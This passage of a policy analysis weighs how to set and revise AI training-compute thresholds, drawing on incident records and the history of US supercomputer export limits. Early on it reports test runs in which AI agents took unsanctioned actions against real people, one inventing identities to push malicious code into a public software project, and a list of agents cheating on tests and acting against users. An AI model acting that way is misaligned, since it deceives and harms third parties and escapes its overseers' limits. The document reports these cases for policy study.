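The British institute's own tests come closest to a fair comparison between models because the number of runs is known. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

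| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 64% of the runs, so they would have had most of the incidents even if all seven models were equally likely to misbehave. They had all of them, which suggests a real difference between the models. But the runs weren't independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Some instructions also misled agents into believing they had to go beyond the task's limits to solve it. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.

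AISI's post doesn't give the models' training compute either. If the five models with no incidents were all below 10^26 and the other two above it, the result would modestly support the American threshold. If all seven were above 10^26, the result would provide no evidence about the models the threshold leaves out.

### Why smaller models are mostly missing

All three incidents were discovered because a well-funded organisation was testing powerful models and then looked through its own records. Even so, OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to an attack that began on 11 July. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed them. Few small developers run thousands of cyber tests or employ staff to read the transcripts, and people who download a model usually have no duty to report what it does.

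METR has published one of the few lists that can be filtered by model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and the sources explain much of the pattern:

- 21 cases come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Mythos Preview accounts for 13, Opus 4.7 for 7 and Opus 4.6 for 1.
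- 18 come from METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it.
- 3 come from an OpenAI blog post.
- 2 come from companies that asked not to be named.

Anthropic's system cards supply almost half the list, but this doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others, because a company that publishes more about its failures will have more entries. METR identified more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the 18 most interesting cases. It also acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

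According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the risk assessment for which METR collected the cases. The public documents it names all concern closed models, so the list can't show whether open-weight models from companies such as Moonshot or Z.ai behave better or worse.

Other databases cover more incidents but record less about each model. The AI Incident Database sorts incidents by the developer, the deployer and the system involved, but a developer's name isn't enough to establish training compute when the developer has models on both sides of a threshold. The *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, records what the agent did, how it came to do it, what it had access to, and whether a safeguard worked. Those details would help to separate the model's contribution to an incident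 from the tool's and the user's.

### Making the record usable

The easiest improvement would be to add a field for training compute to incident reports. Developers may regard the exact figure as a trade secret, but a range would be enough: below 10^25, 10^25 to 10^26, 10^26 to 10^27, or above 10^27. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require this by regulation. Because the bill covers only models above 10^26, the two lower ranges would stay empty unless the government also accepted reports about smaller models. The upper two would still help decide whether to raise the threshold to 10^27 if the yearly report gave the number of incidents in each range.

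Reports should also include near misses, in which a model did something dangerous but caused little or no harm, as in AISI's case of the rejected code. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so a regulator would have enough of them to compare models years sooner. But the comparison is useful only to the extent that near misses predict catastrophes. If small accidents mostly come from careless set-ups and catastrophes would mostly come from skilled attackers, a regulator could single out the wrong models even with a thousand near misses.

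Reports from developers below the threshold are harder to get, because these developers might fear that admitting an incident would bring them under the law. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar promise could encourage small AI developers, and users of open-weight models, to come forward. Voluntary reports can prove that a smaller model has caused a serious incident, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

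METR has proposed that companies keep systematic logs and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would also be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

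Investigators with that access could also test the compute threshold by running several models from below it in a sealed copy of the original environment, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. If the smaller models did the same thing about as often as the model in the incident, that would be evidence that the threshold misses models as dangerous as the one it covers. If they failed even after a serious effort to elicit the behavior, that would be evidence that the ability depended on something the larger model had, though showing that this was training compute would require comparing more than one pair of models.

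## Who should bear the burden of proof

Evidence about a threshold will nearly always have gaps, so a rule about who has to prove their case can decide a dispute before anyone has tested a model. The FRONTIER Act doesn't say who bears the burden of proof for changes to its threshold, and AI policy writers disagree about who should.

### Proof of safety before an increase

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a shortage of evidence about AI's risks can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. In their view, thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it makes a process rule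 more useful because registration and documentation supply the missing evidence. They defend compute thresholds for this purpose. If crossing a threshold only means registering a model, setting it too low causes some unneeded paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible" beside the risks.

Casper and colleagues also give reasons to distrust a clean record. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. A system can also work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Industries facing regulation have often asked for more proof to delay it. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

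Casper and colleagues' argument implies that, for reporting duties, anyone who wants to raise a threshold must prove safety, though they don't say so. If a threshold is too low, reports on harmless models accumulate, and the regulator can read them and raise the threshold. If it is too high, developers don't have to report the dangerous models it misses, so evidence of the mistake may not appear until something goes wrong.

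Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, describes a system in which regulators would set the threshold just above the compute of the best existing models, test every model that crossed it, and restrict only those that proved dangerous. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold. The article favours a threshold that slowly rises, because that keeps the duties on a handful of large developers, but each increase has to wait for the tests.

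Requiring proof of safety before raising a threshold becomes unreasonable if the proof must rule out every danger. No number of failed attempts to find a danger can do that, so no threshold would ever rise. The law would have to state how much risk the newly exempt models may pose, as the Clean Air Act does for industrial sources.

### Proof of danger before a new burden

People who would put the burden on the regulator start from the drawbacks of rules. Casper and colleagues quote several of these people and disagree with them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047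 in a letter, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little, because no past data exist to check them against.

The best argument for making regulators prove danger is that developers can't disprove every possible catastrophe. Anyone can describe one, and no test can show that it will never happen. Compliance costs, however, are certain and begin at once, and they burden a firm with ten employees far more than one with ten thousand. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to meet duties that assume control over a model after its release. A regulator who must prove danger has to say which models are dangerous, what they could do and how likely that is, which gives developers specific claims to answer.

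Concern for small developers is a reason to set a threshold high, but not to abolish it. Transformer points out that the usual alternative, testing every model for dangerous abilities, would hurt start-ups most.

Casado's principle also depends on which rules count as existing. He was writing about new regulation, and before a law passes, the existing rules contain no threshold. SB 53 is now in force, so its threshold of 10^26 is part of the existing rules. Under his principle, anyone who wants a higher or lower threshold there would have to justify it.

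Some researchers often placed on this side hold a more moderate view. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". That description fits a ban or a licence, but hardly a duty to register a model. All 17 have since urged governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more and protect outside researchers. They would also avoid relying on training compute alone to decide who has duties. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is also hard to place on this side, because it accepts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm.

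Casper and colleagues call the essay's recommendations vague and say that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument. But both groups would ask for strong evidence before imposing heavy duties and only a little before collecting information, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest.

### One test, a formula or an expiry date

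A third group of proposals would favour neither side. The simplest would apply the same standard of proof in both directions, so someone who wants a threshold of 10^27 and someone who wants 10^25 would each have to show that their number sorts models better than 10^26. This would treat the two challengers equally, but it would still favour 10^26, which would stay in place whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, even though no legislature proved that it was right in the first place.

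Another proposal is to adjust the threshold by formula. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which doesn't represent the main panel's views, said that advances in computing had made fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. An AI law could, for example, set its threshold at a tenth of the previous year's largest training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If one company then used 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and every company's models between the old and new thresholds would drop out of coverage without a test.

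A formula based on algorithmic efficiency would lower the threshold each year, and the two sides would argue about the rate. Legislators would first have to choose between a relative target, which suits a formula tied to the largest training run, and an absolute target, which suits a formula tied to efficiency. But once they agree on the target and the rate, a formula saves years of rulemaking.

A better automatic rule would respond to test results. For example, the threshold could rise to 10^27 if independent testers find that no model between 10^26 and 10^27 can complete a named set of simulated attacks. People who disagree about when dangerous models will appear could still agree on such a rule in advance.

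When a rule has an expiry date, the burden of proof depends on what happens on that date. If the law ends, people who want regulation have to win a new vote. If a temporary increase ends and the threshold falls back to 10^26, people who want the higher number have to win a vote to restore it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an expiry date on the threshold alone could leave developers with no federal duties and few state ones, because the bill's limits on state law have no end date.

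Controls can also continue after the law that authorized them expires. When the statute behind American limits on computer exports expired in 1994, President Clinton kept the limits in force by declaring a national emergency.

### The cost of errors, the data and irreversible mistakes

Much of the dispute comes from different views about how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to cover a harmless one. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false positive, as before. If a share p of the models that an increase would release are dangerous, the increase is worthwhile when

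p × M < (1 − p) × F,

which means that the harmless share, 1 − p, must be above M ÷ (M + F). The same reasoning gives the dangerous share that would justify lowering a threshold, F ÷ (M + F).

| Cost of a miss compared with a false positive | Harmless share needed to raise the threshold | Dangerous share needed to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 5 times | More than 83% | More than 17% |
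| 13 times | More than 93% | More than 7% |
| 50 times | More than 98% | More than 2% |

In the invented figures for different duties, a miss was 5 times as bad as a false positive under a licence and 50 times as bad under a published report. Someone who wants to raise a reporting threshold would therefore have to show that more than 98% of the models it would no longer cover were harmless. A regulator who wanted to lower it would have to show only that more than about 1 in 50 of the newly covered models was dangerous. To lower a licensing threshold, the regulator would have to show that more than 1 in 6 was dangerous.

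The calculation supports part of each position. The same test can show that a threshold catches too many or too few models, but it can heavily favour one side, depending on the duty. Casper and colleagues are right to ask for little evidence of danger before a reporting duty, if the reports prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Casado and Lofgren have a stronger case against licences and bans.

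Using the table requires at least rough estimates of the shares, and developers hold most of the information needed to make them. They have the training records, the model versions without safeguards and the usage logs. They also have reasons not to create such records. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice against writing down hazards, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. If the regulator had to prove danger and couldn't demand data, a developer could protect itself by testing as little as possible. Putting the whole burden on developers would disadvantage small companies, which often can't afford to build a realistic simulation and hire specialists as large ones can. For models below the threshold, there may be no data at all.

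The remaining disagreement is about which mistakes people can undo. A regulator with the power to reverse an increase in the threshold can do so, but nobody can recall the open-weight models that developers released in the meantime. Supporters of strict proof before an increase rely heavily on this point. Keeping the threshold too low can also cause irreversible losses. A start-up that closed because of a licensing rule won't reopen when the threshold rises, and models that developers decided not to build go unreported.

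Waiting for better evidence before raising the threshold is easier to justify under a reporting duty than under a licence. In the invented market, an increase would release 26 harmless models. Keeping them under a reporting duty while testers gathered better evidence would cost $2.6 million, at $100,000 a model. Keeping them under a licence would cost $130 million, at $5 million a model.

### Developers produce the data and the regulator persuades

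The law separates the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, which allows a compromise. Developers would have to supply the data, and the regulator would have to convince a reviewer that the data justify the threshold it chose.

1. The regulator asks every developer with a model in that range for its training compute, test results and incident records, in a standard format.
2. If a developer doesn't answer, the regulator counts its model as dangerous when it adds up the errors.
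3. Independent testers check a random sample of the models, so that developers can't choose which ones get a second look.
4. The regulator publishes the error counts for both numbers, says how much worse it considers a miss than a false positive, and shows that the new number costs less overall.

The second step gives developers a reason to take part. Without it, those with the worst results could stay silent and hope that others' clean results would be enough to raise the threshold. The fourth step prevents the regulator from justifying a change in either direction merely by pointing to a gap in the evidence.

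Lowering a threshold needs a different first step, because developers below it usually have no reporting duties. The regulator would need the power to ask a random sample of them for basic information and to require access to their models for testing at public expense. If the sample contained enough dangerous models, the regulator could propose a lower threshold, and developers could respond with their own tests.

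American chemicals law shows why an AI regulator needs the power to demand data from the start. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that many people were exposed to it, before ordering a manufacturer to test it. But the agency often needed the test results to show the risk. Over the following decades it required tests on only about 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market. In 2016 Congress let the agency order tests without first making those findings. An AI regulator that had to show danger before it could ask for data would face the same difficulty.

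Splitting the burden doesn't make the data reliable. A developer could meet a loosely written duty by handing over tests run with small budgets and weak prompting, which would show very little about what the model can do. The regulator therefore has to specify how testers should elicit abilities and be able to reject poor work. The regulator may also lack staff or enthusiasm, and a duty to persuade has no effect if nobody can make the regulator start. A deadline would help if the law also specified what happens when the regulator misses it. The existing threshold could stay in place for light duties, while models in dispute over heavy duties could be subject only to reporting until the regulator finished its case.

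### Thirty years of limits on computer exports

The United States has revised a legal limit on computing power many times, under pressure from industry and with national security at stake. During the Cold War it restricted the sale of powerful computers to communist countries because they helped with nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare. In 1991 American and Japanese officials agreed to define a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

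The first two rows of the table show the definition of a supercomputer. The others show the level above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to countries such as Russia and China.

| Date of change or announcement | Level (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
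| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The level rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling every ten months on average. Every change in the table was an increase. The government had good reason to keep revising the number, because ordinary business computers kept exceeding it.

### The Stanford study's lower and upper bounds

In 1995 the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study of where to set the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) began with three premises that had to hold for any limit to make sense: some important military problems required powerful computers, some hostile countries could work on those problems, and governments could control the sale of the machines.

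They then worked out a range of practical limits. The lower bound was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control, or of the best machine already available in the countries of concern, whichever was higher. Governments could not track small, cheap machines sold in large numbers through many dealers. A limit below this level would burden sellers without stopping a determined buyer from getting the machines.

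For the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked engineers and military specialists for the least powerful computer that could do each important job. They looked for jobs that needed computing power just above the lower bound, because a limit above what those jobs needed would not cover every computer that could do them. They also noted that the computing power needed for a given job tends to fall over time as software improves. The training compute needed for a given AI capability tends to fall in a similar way.

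In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They judged that a threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 would allow very few military uses that weaker machines hadn't already made possible. A threshold between about 7,000 and 10,000 would release machines suited to processing radar and sonar signals, and one above about 10,000 would also release machines for military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts.

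They recommended a review at least once a year, using a method others could repeat. They also wrote that policymakers could reasonably expect "some of the burden of proof (and cost)" to fall on those who most wanted looser controls, who would have to show that a military use no longer needed a controllable computer. That is close to a split burden, because industry would supply part of the evidence and the government would still set the threshold.

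The government relied heavily on the study when it raised the limits in January 1996. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), later reviewed the decision. Its report, *Export Controls* (1998), found that the study lacked empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. For example, Goodman and colleagues had said that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, but they had not estimated what better tracking would cost. They had also not assessed what the countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. The principal author replied that the government didn't collect the data for such an assessment.

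The government's own work was weaker than the study. Officials couldn't explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study had classed computers below 4,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable. Scientists at the national laboratories had information on how powerful computers could help other countries design nuclear weapons, but the officials making the decision didn't use it. The Department of Energy finished its own study of that risk two and a half years after the change and concluded that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain.

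The 1996 change left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters sold several computers to Russia and China without licences, and 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million.

### Reports to Congress and what the auditors found

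Congress responded with a burden of production. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), reports that Moscow and Beijing had got round the controls prompted the new rules, which Clinton signed in November 1997 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Before raising the level for the more sensitive countries, the President had to send Congress a report covering at least three matters:

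- how far other countries already supplied computers between the old and new levels
- all the militarily significant uses of such computers
- the effect of those uses on American security.

The President then had to wait before the new level took effect. The version in the U.S. Code sets the wait at 60 days, not counting days when Congress has adjourned for the session. The act didn't require Congress to approve the increase, and it had no provision stopping the increase if the report was inadequate.

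GAO (1999) found that the President's July 1999 report didn't fully satisfy the act. The administration had argued that the computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) concluded that the January 2001 increases weren't adequately justified because the President's report had again left out military uses and their effect on security.

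The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had the most detailed review. The President's report predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling computers of that power. GAO checked with the companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. The prediction had come from the industry. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally and because they lacked the resources. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the limits of enforcement, not military uses, had determined the number. Computers at or below the new level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

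The existing limit was a light burden on the industry. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. By the reasoning in the table of error costs, raising the limit should therefore have required strong evidence.

The government did the analysis badly, but it had a serious answer. In a statement from about 1999, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, said that tens of thousands of computers above the 1996 level of 2,000 MTOPS would be available within months. It added that the security agencies had found "no definitive line" between safe and dangerous levels of computing power. In 2002 the State Department admitted gaps in the President's report but said that controls on large computers no longer worked because buyers could link many small ones. But the Defense Department had concluded in an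 October 2001 analysis that linked computers didn't match a single powerful one.

Later events partly support the government. In December 2002, the 33 countries that coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement raised their own level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (BIS, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). The United States' partners had therefore accepted its number within a year. GAO had shown that the decision rested on poor evidence, but that doesn't prove the number was wrong. In 1998 the agencies had no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded exported machines beyond the limit, although secrecy makes such evidence hard to find.

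### How the three positions would have fared

The 1997 act required the President to report on an increase, but not to persuade anyone that it was justified. Three critical audits didn't stop the threshold from rising. To put a real burden on those who raise an AI threshold, the law should say that an increase can't take effect until the report covers every required point.

A rule requiring the government to prove danger would probably have removed the limits sooner, because the government had never systematically collected data on how other countries used powerful computers. Some of that ignorance was avoidable, as the unused information from the nuclear laboratories shows. Under such a rule, an agency could have got rid of a limit it didn't want by not looking for evidence.

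The government often put off reviews until industry pressure built up. A formula tied to the fastest widely sold computers might have updated the threshold more regularly, but it would have followed only the lower bound and ignored what the computers could do for a weapons programme, which Congress wanted the President to consider.

The regular reviews under one test that Goodman and colleagues proposed came closest to an even-handed method. Their group applied the method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Reviewers using this method could find that the case for controls was shrinking but had not disappeared.

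The fixed levels also burdened the officials who enforced them. The 1997 act required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the sensitive countries, and officials had to check the machines after delivery. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that a Commerce official warned of a "significant resource problem", though exporters were then selling only about two such computers a week. By 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding, partly because the Chinese government controlled the schedule. An AI regulator with a fixed threshold and a growing list of covered models could fall behind in the same way.

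### From computers to AI models

Several features of the export limits have close parallels in AI. MTOPS measured raw speed and left out the gains from linking machines together, much as training compute leaves out distillation and the operations a model uses after release. AI thresholds also have a lower bound, because a threshold that covered models developers could train on untrackable equipment would mainly bind those who report honestly. In both cases, industry supplies some of the evidence. Computer makers forecast how soon powerful machines would be widely available, and AI developers now forecast how soon others will match their models. Regulators should check such forecasts independently, as GAO did by contacting ten companies.

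The upper bound is much harder to work out for AI. Goodman and colleagues could ask an engineer which computer would run a particular radar program, because people had already run it. Nobody has a list of the least training compute needed for each dangerous ability, and the amounts would vary with the training recipe. On the other hand, an AI regulator can test a model directly. A computer's danger depended on a foreign buyer's programs and skills, which the American government could seldom observe.

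Foreign supply is a weaker argument against a reporting duty for AI models than it was against American limits on computer exports. An export limit kept nothing from China if China could buy an equally powerful computer from another country. A reporting duty can still give a regulator useful information about an American model when a foreign one is just as capable. Foreign competition matters more for licences and bans, which could send customers elsewhere without reducing the danger.

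A mistaken exemption is harder to contain for an open-weight AI model than for the 17 computers in the Russian laboratory, because users can copy the model without limit. This favours caution about raising a threshold for models whose parameters developers intend to publish. The argument is weaker for closed models, which a developer can withdraw.

Courts would also play a larger part. Export law shielded most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review, so nobody could sue over a poor report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could strike down an arbitrary increase in the threshold, but only if someone with the right to sue brought the case, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. A developer newly covered by a lower threshold could easily show one, but a member of the public who feared a slightly higher risk of catastrophe might not be able to. Judicial review would therefore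 protect developers from an unjustified decrease better than it would protect the public from an unjustified increase.

Congress could correct this by making the check a statutory requirement. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the executive branch to comply fully with the reporting laws before changing or abolishing the export threshold. For an AI threshold, an independent auditor could have, say, 60 days to certify that the regulator's report covered each required finding and that someone other than the developers had checked the main facts. The auditor wouldn't have to agree with the new threshold. The old threshold would stay in force until the report was complete.

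## Two cases worked through: raising a threshold and lowering one

Two cases from 2026 show how the evidence and the burden of proof work together. The first is a public dispute over whether a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations would cover too many models. The second is a test case of whether a threshold of 10^26 misses Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that British and American government testers examined in July.

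### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching its own draft AI bill to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's "Advanced AI Framework", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In that framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

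David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected the next day. In a post on X quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that the costs would weigh most on smaller firms. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that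 this "could not be more obvious".

Anthropic's main public reply to critics of the draft hardly touched on compute. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces the reply, a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino listed four main criticisms: overriding state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft took account of the summer's incidents. When accused of regulatory capture, Anthropic usually points to exemptions for small developers. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting" a $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED thought a handful of start-ups arguably could.

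Sacks invests in technology companies and Anthropic competes with them, so both have an interest in the outcome, but those interests are not evidence about what a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can do.

### What Sacks's side has to prove

Showing that 10^25 is too low requires a higher threshold for comparison. The natural candidate is 10^26, which California and New York already use. A federal threshold of 10^27 would be harder to defend. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers of models between 10^26 and 10^27 could therefore no longer face some requirements that apply to them now.

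| Proposition | Best evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models use about 10^27 operations | Sacks's figure, which fits the growth trend | Developers' training records |
| Many models lie between 10^25 and 10^26 | Kumar and Manning's forecast of about 53 at the end of 2026 | A current list with error ranges for compute |
| Nearly all of them are harmless | Some developers' reports from 2024 of no dangerous capabilities | Tests of all of them, or of a random sample, with safeguards off |
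| The bill would reach small developers | Sacks's prediction | The bill's exact definition of a covered developer and a list of firms that meet it |
| The burden outweighs the harm prevented | General arguments about fixed costs | Compliance costs and an estimate of what the duties achieve |

The first proposition is probably true. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train in February 2025. If the largest training run has grown 5x a year since then, it would reach about 8 × 10^27 by the end of November 2026, which makes Sacks's figure look cautious. The second proposition is also reasonably well supported, although the forecast includes image and video models that the bill might not cover.

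The third proposition matters most under an absolute target, and it has the weakest support. The 2024 reports are out of date, because if efficiency has improved 6x a year, a run of 10^25 operations in late 2026 is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^26 with late-2024 methods. There is also some evidence against the proposition. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definite proof. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it puts at 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

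### Why distance from the frontier doesn't show that a model is harmless

Sacks compares the threshold with the largest models but draws a conclusion about the models in between. Two hypothetical markets show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Proposed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Least compute used for any dangerous model | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
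| Models between 10^25 and 10^26 | 53 | 53 |
| Dangerous models among them | 30 | 0 |

The threshold is a hundredth of the largest run in both markets. Raising it to 10^26 operations would exempt 30 dangerous models in Market A and none in Market B. If one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the largest run would be a thousand times the current threshold, but none of the 53 models would be any safer.

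The gap would matter under a relative target, which depends on how far a model is behind the best. But compute is only a rough guide to that distance, as the comparison of Kimi K2 with Grok 3 showed, so a critic would still need test scores.

### How many dangerous models an increase could release

The formula for weighing errors, applied to 53 models, gives the largest number of dangerous models that raising the threshold to 10^26 could exempt while still being worthwhile.

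| Cost of a miss compared with a false positive | Most dangerous models among the 53 |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 |
| 13 times | 3 |
| 50 times | 1 |

Anthropic's framework would require developers to test for four kinds of risk, publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme. On the invented costs used earlier, the ratio is probably between 5, the figure for a licence, and 50, the figure for a report. Sacks's side would therefore have to show that the number of dangerous models among the 53 is below a limit of between 1 and 8, depending on the ratio, and there isn't enough test evidence to support any figure.

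The framework largely addresses his separate complaint about small firms. A run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, on Heim and Koessler's figures, so nearly any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford one. The revenue test therefore decides most cases, rather than the compute threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would mainly exempt rich companies with mid-sized models.

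Sacks's argument is strongest in its claim about what will "eventually" happen. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but AI revenue may grow much faster than prices, which would bring in more firms every year. The framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least annually, but the draft bill may not allow this. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the bill's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with those in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress alone could update the numbers, a forecast of how many firms will pass both tests by 2030 would be useful evidence for a higher or faster-rising money test, but not for a higher compute threshold.

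### Choosing a model for the opposite case

A good test case against the 10^26 threshold is an open-weight model that probably took less compute than that and did well on tests of a dangerous ability. There is some evidence that DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, took less. The commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #166* that limited compute had forced DeepSeek to concentrate on efficiency. But he also judged that V4 was not a frontier model, and V4-Pro lagged well behind the leaders in AISI's tests. Kimi K3 is a better choice because it has completed a full simulated attack on a corporate network.

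Its training compute has to be estimated from what Moonshot did before. Kimi K2, from July 2025, took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations by the parameter formula. If Moonshot's compute grew as fast as that of the largest developers, at 5x a year, Kimi K3 took about 1.5 × 10^25. That is an extrapolation from one model and an industry trend, so it deserves the widest of Epoch's error ranges, a factor of 31 either way. The range runs from about 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances are:

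| Kimi K3's training compute | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | 42% |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 40% |
| Above 10^26 | 18% |

There is an 82% chance that the American thresholds leave Kimi K3 out. It is much less clear that a threshold of 10^25 would include it.

Open weights help narrow this down. Anyone with the model's files can count how many parameters the model uses for each token, which leaves the number of training tokens as the main unknown. If the files showed 100 billion active parameters, for example, pre-training would need about 167 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations, 11 times as many as Kimi K2 used. An analyst who thought that implausible could conclude, without information from Moonshot, that pre-training stayed below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would need a separate estimate, since the FRONTIER Act counts it too.

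### What the case against 10^26 has to prove

| Proposition | Best evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 took less than 10^26 operations | The extrapolation from Kimi K2 | Moonshot's records, or its token count and reinforcement learning compute |
| It can do what the law treats as dangerous | One success in 10 attempts at "The Last Ones" | More attempts, and a simulation with active defenders |
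| It gives help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere | Its lead over earlier open-weight models | A comparison with attackers who use those models |
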